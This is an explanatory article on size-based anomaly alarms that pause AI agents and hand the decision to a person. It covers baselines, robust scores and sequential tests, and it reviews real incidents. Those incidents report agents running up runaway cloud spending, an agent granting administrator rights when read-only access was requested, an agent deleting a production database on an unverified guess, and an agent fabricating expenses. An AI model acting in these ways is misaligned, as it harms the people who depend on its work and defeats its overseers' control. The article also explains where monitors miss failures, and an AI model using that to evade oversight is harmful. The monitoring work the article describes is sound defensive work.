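# Magnitude anomalies as a trigger for AI agents to stop and ask a human

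## What is a magnitude anomaly, and why would an agent stop for one?

A magnitude anomaly is an action or series of actions by an AI agent that is far larger in scale, spending or permissions than you would expect from the agent's record or task. For example, an agent that normally restarts one server might start restarting two thousand. The proposal is that the agent should then pause, holding the action and any steps that depend on it, and escalate, giving a person the decision and the information needed to make it. Payment companies and stock exchanges were stopping unusual transactions in roughly this way long before language model agents existed.

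The word "anomaly" often has a wider meaning. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), which covers the operation and maintenance of agents, uses it for any faulty step, including errors of reasoning, planning and memory. A magnitude anomaly concerns only size and may not be a fault.

### Agents, tool calls and the action log

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, describes agents by their common features. They plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. In current agents, a language model does the planning and acts through tools, which are pieces of software for tasks such as writing a file, querying a database or making a payment. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and fills in its inputs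 (place order, item 1182, quantity 2), and surrounding software executes it. A short program can compare the quantity with a reference value and pause the call before the software executes it.

The action log records past calls, with their sizes, costs and targets. Any comparison with history depends on this log, and many deployments may not have a good one. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that enterprises need for monitoring. Cost is part of the problem. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank for which logging every model call, reasoning step and tool invocation becomes impractical, and recommends keeping less detail. A size check can still work with less detail,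 since it needs only a few fields per action.

Those fields cover three kinds of jump. Scale is the number of objects or calls, which can differ because a single call can delete a whole folder. Spending is money, including the agent's own computing bill. Permissions are what the agent may read, change or authorise. They have no natural unit, so a jump in them is harder to express as a number.

Suppose a laboratory lets an agent reorder its supplies. The agent's past orders have a median of $40, and ordinary orders fall within a factor of two of that, between $20 and $80. One day the agent tries to place an order for $4,000, a hundred times the median. On another day it places a hundred $40 orders in one afternoon, so the total is also $4,000 although each order looks normal. On a third day it requests the right to add a company to the laboratory's list of approved suppliers. Adding the company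 costs nothing and changes only one record, but the request is a jump in permissions.

### Caps, approval rules and alarms

Three different devices can stop the buying agent, and discussions of agent safety tend to run them together.

A hard cap is a fixed limit that blocks further action once reached, whatever the agent's history. IMDA describes one at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the company declares a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a buffer. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond the declared limits.

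An approval rule requires a person's consent for certain types of action, whatever their size. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, reads files freely but by default needs approval to edit a file, run a shell command or make a network request.

An anomaly alarm compares an action with past actions. IMDA lists "outlier or atypical behaviour" as a separate ground for human approval, alongside high stakes and irreversibility. Its example is a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as the median distance.

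Suppose the laboratory has a cap of $5,000 per order, an approval rule for hazardous chemicals, and an alarm at ten times the median order. The devices then respond quite differently to the same orders:

| Order | Hard cap | Approval rule | Anomaly alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 of gloves | passes | passes | passes |
| $35 of a hazardous solvent | passes | pauses | passes |
| $4,000 of gloves | passes | passes | pauses |
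| $6,000 of gloves | blocks | passes | pauses |

Real systems mix these. IMDA also suggests that users might require approval for purchases above an amount they choose. The agent then pauses for consent, as it would under an approval rule, but a fixed number triggers the pause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several conditions, telling the agent to escalate if the estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds the agent's autonomous spending limit. None of these conditions depends on the agent's past behavior. The guide also counts purchases as irreversible, so under a strict reading the buying agent would need consent for every $40 order. Much of the appeal of an anomaly alarm is that it avoids these routine requests.

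### The four parts of an alarm

Every anomaly alarm has a measure, a baseline, a threshold and a response. For the buying agent, the measure might be the dollar amount of one order, and the baseline might be the median and usual spread of past orders. The threshold might be ten times the median, and the response might be to hold the order and message the laboratory manager. A weakness in any of the four can make the alarm useless.

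With dollars per order as the measure, the afternoon of a hundred $40 orders raises no alarm. Dollars per day would have caught it.

The baseline needs regular updates because an agent's normal behaviour changes. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends building the baseline from two to four weeks of data, then updating it over weekly windows for agents still under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable agents. Without updates, according to the page, the alarm will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

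An operator can set the threshold without any recorded failures, which helps because most laboratories have no collection of disastrous orders to learn from. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, score a set of runs known to have succeeded and place the threshold so that 10% of them would exceed it. This method lets the operator choose the rate of needless pauses in advance, but not the rate at which failures are caught.

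Responses to an anomaly vary widely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation strictly as suspending the agent's execution until a higher authority answers, whether that is a person, a more authorised agent or an external workflow. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers can exploit agents, proposes reducing the agent's autonomy when an anomaly appears, for instance by switching it to dry runs and requiring a human in the loop. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a commercial product, builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags the agent for a spike in sign-ins or for access to resources it does not usually touch. Administrators can then disable the agent, confirm that an attacker has compromised it, or mark the alarm as false. But all of these detections run offline, so they can be used to restrict what a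 suspect agent does next but not to block the action that triggered the alarm. In other guidance, Microsoft notes that organisations need both detection and enforcement, because alarms have no effect without enforcement and policies have no signals to act on without detection.

An alarm can stop an order that someone wanted, such as a $4,000 centrifuge (a false alarm), or fail to stop one that nobody wanted, such as $60 of the wrong reagent (a miss). The base rate is the share of all orders that are unwanted. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, so if the manager answers ten pauses in a month and nine of the orders were fine, precision is one in ten. Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the alarm's design. When hardly any orders are unwanted, even a good alarm mostly stops wanted ones. Naagarajan and Streif find this low precision with their own monitor when failures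 are rare, and they recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review rather than to replace the review.

### Why size is an attractive signal

Measuring size takes very little computation. The standard way to watch an agent is to have a second language model judge every step, which according to *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) costs more than the agent itself. The paper tests monitors that need only microseconds per step and learn only from healthy runs. Across 2,823 runs, they caught 71% of failures with false alarms limited to 5%. This supports lightweight monitoring in general more than size checks in particular, because the monitors add up surprises over several channels of a run's activity, and the failures included fabricated results and drift away from the goal.

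A quick check can also determine when to run a slower, more thorough one. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers, which look for policy violations in model outputs, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive analysis only on what the light check flagged. Comparing dollar amounts would be a natural first check of this kind.

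The argument from bounded loss does not depend on experiments. If every order above $400 waits for a person to review it, a single unreviewed order can waste at most $400, whether the cause is a misread catalogue, a software fault or a thief, and nobody has to foresee the cause. Srikumar and Nguyen make a related point against relying only on restrictions built into an agent's design, which in their view assume that one can predict the failures. However, the threshold limits the loss from each order, not the total across many orders, and it limits only the kind of loss being measured.

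Several common errors also tend to make an agent's actions larger. An agent that confuses units may order a hundred boxes of gloves instead of a hundred gloves. An agent stuck in a loop repeats the same call, which raises the count. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps to reorder far too much stock. Someone who hijacks the agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads would probably try to place an order larger than $40 of pipette tips.

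It is less clear how closely failure and size are related in practice. Naagarajan and Streif tested how well transcript length separates failures from successes in 660 runs of agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run is longer than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.740 for the airline tasks and 0.456 for the retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. Counting steps did somewhat better, at 0.769 and 0.585. Length is only loosely related to spending or scale, but a rule taken from the airline agent would have been of little or no use for the retail agent, which is a reason to build the baseline from the agent's own work.

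### Why size can mislead

An unusually large order can be legitimate. Laboratories do buy freezers, and some spend whatever is left of their budget in the last week of the financial year. The definition partly accounts for this by referring to the agent's task as well as its record. If a researcher has just told the agent to buy a particular $4,000 centrifuge, the order is large but expected. An alarm that compares amounts only with past orders will pause it anyway. One such pause takes the manager a minute, but with dozens a week, the manager would learn to approve orders without reading them.

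A harder objection is that small actions can be ruinous. One email can disclose a patient's records, and one short command can erase a database. A $35 bottle of the wrong solvent can do more damage than $4,000 of surplus gloves. A dollar threshold won't help in these cases, and lowering it only adds false alarms. They need an approval rule, or a measure of how many things an action can affect and how badly.

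An alarm that looks for upward jumps cannot detect a failure to act, such as an order the agent never placed. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, most failing agents stopped early and ended with a fluent message. Only 66 of 596 failures contained a step, confirmed by replay, that put the goal out of reach. This limitation is perhaps tolerable, since a missing box of gloves is a nuisance and someone will notice, but it means that the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the agent is doing its job.

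An agent's work also changes. When the laboratory starts a new project, its orders may triple in a week for good reasons, and the old baseline will flag many of them. Updating the baseline faster reduces these flags but also lets growth pass as normal.

### Matching the monitoring to the stakes

If no single signal is enough and every pause takes up someone's attention, an operator has to decide which agents to watch closely. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which Partnership on AI published on 11 September 2025, addresses this decision. Madhulika Srikumar is the lead author, with co-authors from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. The report defines real-time failure detection as automated systems that track an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either halt execution or escalate to human oversight.

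The report makes the strength of detection depend on three factors. Stakes are how serious the consequences would be if the agent failed. They are low for scheduling a meeting and high for altering critical code or handling financial data. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the action. Financial transactions, deletions and sent messages all count as irreversible. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent with predefined tools and no lasting memory is constrained, unlike one that selects and chains tools as it goes and remembers across sessions.

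By these criteria, the laboratory's buying agent needs only modest supervision while it reorders gloves from a fixed catalogue. If the agent has a web browser, a credit card and a free choice of sellers, the case for holding a $4,000 order before payment is much stronger, even though the jump is the same size. Partnership on AI also wants checks before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches everything. Checking each order's amount is a check before action, and keeping a running daily total is a check across steps. Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that poorly calibrated monitoring will either overwhelm people with alarms or let critical failures through.

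So using one threshold for every action is probably a mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that adaptive thresholds could outperform fixed ones by accounting for how important the task is, how reversible the action is, and how much risk has accumulated over the session. It lists how to set such thresholds as an open research question.

Some companies already sort their agents' work along these lines. Dayos, an automation firm in IMDA's collection of cases, scored every type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight would be. Its agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%. As IMDA describes them, the tiers don't depend on volume. If the agent reset a thousand passwords in an hour, each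 reset would still count as minor and fully reversible, and no engineer might notice until one sampled the agent's decisions in the biweekly audit.

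## Which real agent failures would such an alarm have caught?

The thousand password resets would have triggered an alarm on volume, but that failure is hypothetical. Several real failures are documented well enough to estimate when an alarm could have fired and how much damage the agent would already have done.

The failures fall into three groups. In the first, the number of calls or the amount of money rose so far that almost any alarm could have stopped most of the loss. In the second, the agent may have needed only one call, so an alarm would have worked only if it measured reach, meaning how many objects an action can affect and how severely, regardless of the number of calls. In the third, every action was ordinary in size. The estimates below use thresholds chosen with hindsight, so they probably make the alarm look more effective than it would have been in use.

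### Runaway calls and spending

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes the fastest loss of money among these failures. A global financial services company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and write directly in internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for missing data), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying new corrections instead of stopping. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the report for the security press, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026)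 retells the case in detail.

The number of calls jumped, and the money followed at about $3.30 a call. Churchill's account gives no figure for the agent's normal workload. Suppose that it usually needed ten calls to settle a record, and that the company had set an alarm at ten times that number. The loss would then have depended on what the alarm did when it fired:

| What the alarm does | Calls made | Approximate cost |
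|---|---|---|
| Pauses the agent after 100 calls | 100 | $330 |
| Pauses the agent after 1,000 calls | 1,000 | $3,300 |
| Messages a manager after 100 calls, who stops the agent ten minutes later | at least 2,600 | at least $8,700 |
| Reads the billing data the next day | 15,000 | $50,000 |

The agent was making at least 250 calls a minute, so it would have reached its hundredth call in less than half a minute. Even a threshold of 1,000 calls, a hundred times the supposed norm, would have saved more than 90% of the money. In a loop this long, the exact threshold matters far less than whether the alarm can pause the agent without waiting for someone to read a message.

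The alarm might not have protected the live transactions, because an agent with write access could have damaged them in its first ten attempts, well before reaching any sensible threshold. Churchill's remedy is to narrow the agent's permissions so that it can only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies.

Churchill's article recommends a hard ceiling, checked before each billable call, and an agent that stops and escalates when it meets an error it cannot resolve. Either would have worked here, but stopping at the error would have worked soonest, after one failed tool call and a few dollars. An anomaly alarm, which the article does not ask for, is a backup for agents that keep retrying anyway.

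The agent that tried to scan DN42 cost its operator less, but ran for much longer. DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident from the network's side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On 9 May 2026 the agent asked the administrators to register it, saying that its user wanted an index of the network. The agent had to finish by the following week, when its key to Amazon's cloud, AWS, would expire.

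According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to the AWS account. The agent launched five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. It then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, which duplicated all of them. The operator noticed about a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 appeared on their card. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894.

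The right comparison for an alarm to make here is not obvious. If the agent had never launched a machine before, its action log would have held no baseline. The needs of the task offer a better one. Most DN42 nodes run on small rented servers, and members of the network estimated that the scan would have fitted on one costing $5 a month. At that price, $6,531 would have paid for more than a century. The agent's plan was also out of proportion to its own goal. It aimed to scan at 20 gigabits per second, but the five machines had a combined bandwidth of 112.5 gigabits per second, not counting the duplicates.

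How much money an alarm could have saved depends on where its data came from. AWS's budget alerts use billing data, which can take up to 24 hours to show a cost, so an alert on spending would have arrived at about the same time as the card charge. AWS logs the launch of a machine within minutes, so an alert on launches of large machines would have arrived that quickly. Ten minutes at the day's average of roughly $270 an hour would have cost about $45. A check on the request before AWS carried it out would have come before any money was spent.

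An alert on launches might have missed part of the bill. Lan Tian describes members of the network toying with the agent, including by trying to waste its outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for. Machines that were already running would have incurred that cost.

InfoQ discusses the DN42 bill alongside a theft that caused an even larger jump in spending. A three-person agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and spent $14,000 in one day on calls to Anthropic's Claude models, roughly a thousand times the usual monthly bill. That amount was far above any reasonable baseline, but the figures arrived too late for anyone to act on them.

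Even delayed billing data would have been enough to catch an overrun at Amazon itself. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, reports that the company spent $1.8 million on a job for Claude that overshot its budget by 860% and failed, which implies a budget of just under $190,000. The work was routine coding, and according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, the overspending went unnoticed for nearly five months. If the spending was even, the job exhausted its budget in about sixteen days. An alarm at twice the budget would have fired after a month, with $1.4 million still unspent, and a day's delay in the billing data would have cost only roughly $12,000 more. Constantin points out that Amazon sells tools for this problem, so the obstacle was presumably not technical.

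### Few calls, large reach

In the next two cases, an alarm on money would have had little or nothing to measure, and an alarm on the number of calls might have been no more useful.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such failure inside Anthropic. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which cluster software runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, so they did no harm.

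A single line of shell script can loop over two thousand pods, so a count of tool calls might have come to one. If the agent usually worked on a handful of pods at a time, an alarm that counted pods could have caught the jump to two thousand before the first process died.

Still, this is weaker evidence for a size alarm than it may seem, because the classifier looks for destructive actions rather than large ones, and Anthropic does not attribute the block to the number of pods. Its two other examples involve no large count. In one, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site, and in the other it answered a request for read-only billing access with a full administrator role. The number of pods is also a poor measure of severity. Someone who runs a cluster may well want an agent to clear two thousand idle pods without stopping to ask. This command was dangerous because training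 jobs were in progress, so a useful measure of reach would need to include what the pods were doing.

ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* gives the account of Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. That one call deleted the production database and all the backups on the volume in nine seconds, according to Crane.

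The deletion took one call, which named one volume and had no direct cost, so an alarm that counted calls, spending or volumes would have let it through. To catch it, the alarm would have had to look up the volume before the call ran and find that it held live data and the only recent backups. The agent had not done that. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not verified this. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is not very reliable evidence of the cause, but this one is consistent with the rest of what happened.

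An alarm would also have needed to pause the call before it ran, because a manager could not have answered a message within nine seconds. An alert a few minutes after the event would have been quick enough for DN42, but here the database would already have been gone. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that each agent needs its own behavioural baseline and a real-time audit trail. For PocketOS, a baseline of how many calls the agent makes would have been useless, but one of which systems it touches might have worked if the agent had never touched production before.

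Requiring human approval for every deletion would have worked without any need to measure reach. But an agent would also have to pause before clearing each scratch volume, which could happen many times a day in a test environment. Railway instead recovered the data and changed its API so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, as was already the case for deletions made through its dashboard. This also makes slow alarms useful again, since an alert that arrives an hour after a deletion now leaves almost two days to undo it.

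### Errors of ordinary size

*I Watched an AI Agent Fabricate $47,000 in Expenses Before Anyone Noticed* (Ugochukwu, 2026) describes a financial technology company in Austin, Texas, that used an agent to process staff expenses. The agent scanned receipts, sorted them into categories and handled approvals. Three months after the launch, in September 2024, it was inventing restaurants. It produced 340 plausible entries worth just over $47,000, and nobody noticed for three weeks, until an accountant found them during a routine reconciliation. The address listed for one restaurant, the Riverside Bistro, was a park.

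The total is close to the ledger agent's $50,000, but the money accumulated roughly five hundred times more slowly. The average false entry was about $138, a normal price for a business dinner. An alarm set at ten times the median expense would not have flagged an entry of that size. A measure of reach would not have helped either, because each entry affected only one record.

An alarm on the daily total might have done slightly better. The agent added about sixteen false entries a day. If employees normally filed a hundred expenses a day, that raised the count by 16%, which is less than the difference between a quiet Monday and the end of a quarter. A threshold tight enough to catch it would have fired constantly. Also, if the company had built its baseline from the most recent two to four weeks of data, as AWS's guidance suggests, most of that data could have come from weeks when the agent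 was already making up expenses.

A comparison with something outside the agent's record, in this case a map, exposed the false entries. Checking that each merchant exists, or matching each expense to a card payment, would have caught the first false entry as easily as the last. These checks test whether an entry is true, whatever its size. An operator with only a size alarm will probably miss errors like these until someone reviews the accounts.

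The sourcing is poor, however. Ugochukwu's article is an opinion piece by one consultant, who cites a confidentiality agreement and does not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the figures. The case is better read as a plausible example than as an established fact. There is some evidence that this type of failure is not rare. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, collects 137 incidents in which agents damaged real systems, lost money or acted without authorisation, and classes 29 of them as "hidden corruption".

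### Why these cases give no rate

Incidents like these show what can happen and what an alarm could have done about it, but not how often agents fail or what share of failures an alarm would catch. Larger collections have the same limitation. Cyera started from more than 7,200 public reports of security and operational incidents involving AI and verified 344 cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. A failure rate can't be calculated from these figures because all 7,200 reports describe incidents, and public reports don't include the number of agent runs in which nothing went wrong.

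The selection is also biased towards large failures. A $50,000 bill run up in under an hour gets reported, but a few invented dinners may never be discovered. The public hears about near misses only when a company chooses to describe them, and Anthropic described the two-thousand-pod case in an article promoting the feature that stopped it. So the cases that are easy for an alarm to catch, where something jumped by a factor of a hundred or more, probably make up a smaller share of all failures than of publicized ones.

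With that caution, Cyera's collection still suggests where a spending alarm would fall short. Deletion of data or code accounts for about half of the 137 damage incidents (65 in the text, 69 in the chart). Financial harm accounts for 19 in the text and 10 in the chart. Even on the higher figure, a company that monitored only its agents' spending would have been watching for a small minority of the publicly reported damage.

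Collections of failures also leave out large actions that people wanted. An engineer who needed 240 processors for a legitimate job would have set off the same alert as the DN42 agent.

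## How is a jump measured against an agent's own history?

Launching 240 processors is a jump for an agent that has never launched any, but routine for one that rents 200 every week. To tell the two apart, an alarm needs a score that measures how far a new action lies from the agent's baseline. Most of the arithmetic comes from factory quality control and is simple enough to run before every tool call. Choosing the baseline is harder, and a bad choice can make the score misleading even when the formula is sound.

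### Why the usual score fails on money

The z-score is a value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations (SD): z = (x − mean) / SD. A common rule flags anything beyond 3. If the values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about one in 740 will be more than 3 SD above the mean.

Suppose the laboratory's buying agent has placed 60 orders, 59 of them for $40 and one for a legitimate $5,000 microscope. The mean is $123 and the SD is $640, so an alarm set at three SDs above the mean goes off at about $2,040. An order for $1,900 is nearly fifty times the usual amount, but it is only 2.8 SDs above the mean and doesn't trigger the alarm. The microscope order raised the threshold this far mostly by inflating the SD.

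Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a guide for quality-control staff, give an example in which outliers hide each other. Eight of their ten numbers lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3, yet the z-scores of those two are only 1.87 and 1.91. The guide also states that no z-score in a sample of n values can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten values. An alarm with a threshold of 3 will therefore never fire if it scores each new order against a window of ten that includes that order, even if the order is for a million dollars. Leaving the new order out of its own baseline removes this limit, but an earlier outlier in the baseline still inflates the standard deviation and can hide a new one.

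### A robust score on a logarithmic scale

The remedy in Iglewicz and Hoaglin is to replace both the mean and the SD with quantities that a few odd values can hardly move. The median takes the place of the mean. For the spread they use the median absolute deviation, or MAD: take each value's distance from the median, then take the median of those distances. Nearly half of the values can be wildly wrong before either figure becomes meaningless. The new score is

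M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

where the constant puts the MAD on the same footing as an SD for normally distributed data. They suggest flagging scores beyond 3.5. On their ten numbers, the two outliers now score 25.9 and 26.3.

Amounts of money also need to be converted to logarithms, because they tend to vary by factors. For this agent, whose median order is $40, an $80 order is as ordinary as a $20 one, but it is twice as far from the median in dollars. On a log scale, the two are equally far from it. The guide shows this effect with lead levels in the blood of 33 children whose fathers worked at a battery plant. A standard rule flags the highest reading as an outlier on the ordinary scale but flags nothing on the log scale.

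For the buying agent, the score becomes

score = (log₁₀ x − log₁₀ median) / spread

where the spread is the MAD of the logged amounts divided by 0.6745. Take a median of $40 and a spread of 0.3, which corresponds to a factor of two.

| Order | Multiple of the median | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 2 | 1.0 |
| $160 | 4 | 2.0 |
| $449 | 11 | 3.5 |
| $1,900 | 48 | 5.6 |
| $4,000 | 100 | 6.7 |

The threshold of 3.5 falls near $449, close to the simple rule of ten times the median. Unlike that rule, it adapts to how regular the agent is. If the agent's orders rarely strayed more than 10% from $40, the spread would be about 0.04 and the limit would be $55. But an agent whose orders vary by a factor of four gets a limit of about $5,000, so the least predictable agent has the most room. I would not want that agent to run without a hard cap.

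The formula also fails on the record of 59 identical orders. More than half of the values equal the median, so the MAD is zero, and an order for $41 would get an infinite score. Real agents produce such records, for instance by renewing the same subscription every week. The usual fix is to set a minimum spread. With a minimum of 0.1, the limit for that agent would be about $90. The data don't determine this minimum, so someone has to decide how much variation is harmless.

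A log score also measures how surprising a jump is, not how much damage it could do. Going from $4,000 to $8,000 adds one point, the same as going from $40 to $80, although the extra loss is a hundred times larger. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that a cleverly chosen scale can hide real outliers, so there should be a reason for using the logarithm besides the fact that it reduces alarms.

### Shifts that no single order reveals

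If the agent's typical order doubles to $80 and stays there, a typical new order scores about 1, which is unremarkable. If the logarithms of the order amounts follow a normal distribution, a single-order threshold of 3.5 would take about 160 orders on average to trigger.

E. S. Page dealt with this problem in 1954, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, by adding up deviations over time. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, starts at zero and changes with every new score z:

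S = max(0, S + z − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

The allowance k is subtracted from the total at each order so that ordinary variation does not build up. Operators usually set it to half the shift they want to catch. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a run of $160 orders (z = 2) raises S to 1.5, 3, 4.5 and then 6, which sets off the alarm on the fourth order. A run of $80 orders adds only 0.5 per order and sets off the alarm on the eleventh.

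The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent scores more weight than old ones:

E = λz + (1 − λ) × (previous E).

With λ = 0.2, the latest order has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. The alarm fires when E exceeds L√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is 0.979 for the common choice L = 2.938. For the $160 orders, E is 0.40, 0.72, 0.976 and then 1.18, so this alarm also fires on the fourth order.

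*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, compares how many observations each method needs on average. The figures apply to normally distributed values with a known mean and standard deviation.

| Lasting shift, in SDs | Single value beyond 3 | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
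| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

For a shift of one SD, the running methods are about four times as fast and also raise fewer false alarms. For a large jump the single-value test wins, and with an agent that can spend $4,000 in one call, the difference between the first order and the second is worth having. The chapter notes that operators often run a CUSUM and a single-value test side by side. (Growth in small steps is harder for both running methods if the baseline keeps moving with it.)

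Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982 that the CUSUM should restart at h/2 instead of zero after a pause, in case the repair has not worked. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-SD shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average gap between false alarms shrinks only from 465 observations to 430. If the laboratory manager has just corrected the agent's catalogue and restarted it, a few more large orders would be enough to stop it again.

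### Counts and rates

The hundred $40 orders placed in one afternoon still need a separate measure, such as orders per day, because each order scores zero and leaves S and E unchanged.

If orders arrive independently at an average of four a day, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each daily total. Twelve or more would occur on fewer than one day in a thousand, so twelve is a reasonable threshold. The check should run at each new order and count the orders from the previous 24 hours, because a check at midnight would come after all hundred orders of the bad afternoon had been placed. Checking at each order would hold the twelfth, after the agent had spent $440.

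A common shortcut is to set the alarm at a multiple of the baseline. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests initial alarms at three times the baseline rate of tool calls, five times the session average for tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and twice the historical average for the cost of a workflow with several agents. Fixed multiples are easy to explain, but they are too sensitive for agents with low volumes and not sensitive enough for busy ones. An agent that averages one order a day will reach three or more on about 8% of days by chance alone. For an agent that makes 400 calls an hour, random variation is around 20 calls, so an alarm at 1,200 requires a deviation forty times that size.

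The Poisson calculation assumes that calls are independent, but an agent's calls rarely are. One user request can set off thirty searches within a minute, followed by none for an hour. Real counts therefore vary more than the formula allows, and the alarm fires too often. It is safer to apply the robust log score to past hourly counts from the action log, after adding one to each count because zero has no logarithm.

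### When the largest values matter most

The log score still assumes that the logged amounts are roughly normal, which may not hold for the largest purchases. Many spending records have heavy tails, meaning that very large values occur much more often than a normal curve fitted to the middle of the data would predict. Two methods do not assume normality.

Extreme-value methods model only the top of the record. Choose a high level u. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which gives

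P(X > x) = p × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where p is the share of past values above u, σ sets the scale of the excess, and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 past orders exceeded $200, and that the fit gives σ = $100 and ξ = 0.5. An operator who wants to stop an order so large that it should occur once in 10,000 orders would set the threshold at $2,000. If ξ were close to zero, a much lighter tail, the threshold would be about $660. Ten large orders are not enough to tell these two cases apart with any confidence. The method makes the uncertainty about the tail visible, but it can't remove it without more data.

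A conformal p-value uses only ranks. Give every past action a score for strangeness, score the new action in the same way, and compute

p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If the new action comes from the same process as the old ones, so that every ordering of them was equally likely, the chance of a p-value at or below 0.01 is at most 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution. This method also needs a long record. With 60 past orders, the smallest possible p-value is 1/61, or about 0.016, so an alarm set at 0.01 could never fire. An alarm set at 0.001 needs at least 999 past orders. The p-value also depends only on the new order's rank, so if the largest past order was $150, a $160 order and a $4,000 order get the same p-value.

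An agent with a few dozen purchases probably has too little data for either method. Both suit measures that accumulate quickly, such as tokens per call or rows changed per query.

### Whose history to use

Comparing each actor with its own profile is a practice from computer security. *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (Denning, 1987) proposed that a system could detect break-ins and other abuse by monitoring its audit records for abnormal patterns of use. The model keeps statistical profiles of how subjects, such as users, behave towards objects, such as files, and has rules for learning those profiles and detecting departures from them. An agent's action log is an audit record in this sense, with the agent as the subject.

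An agent's own record is the most specific baseline, but it can mix several kinds of work. Suppose the buying agent orders pipette tips for $40 every few days and antibodies for $900 once a quarter. The antibody orders will set off the alarm four times a year. Iglewicz and Hoaglin observe that outliers sometimes reveal structure that the analyst has ignored, such as morning and afternoon samples lumped together. A separate baseline for each category of goods would solve the problem here. But every split leaves fewer orders in each baseline, and after a year the one for antibodies would contain only four.

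Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend keeping every outlier in the data with a note of its cause. For an agent, the note would be the manager's answer. Approved orders can then count towards the baseline, while rejected ones stay in the log but are left out of the calculation. Otherwise, repeated rejected attempts to spend $4,000 would gradually make $4,000 look normal.

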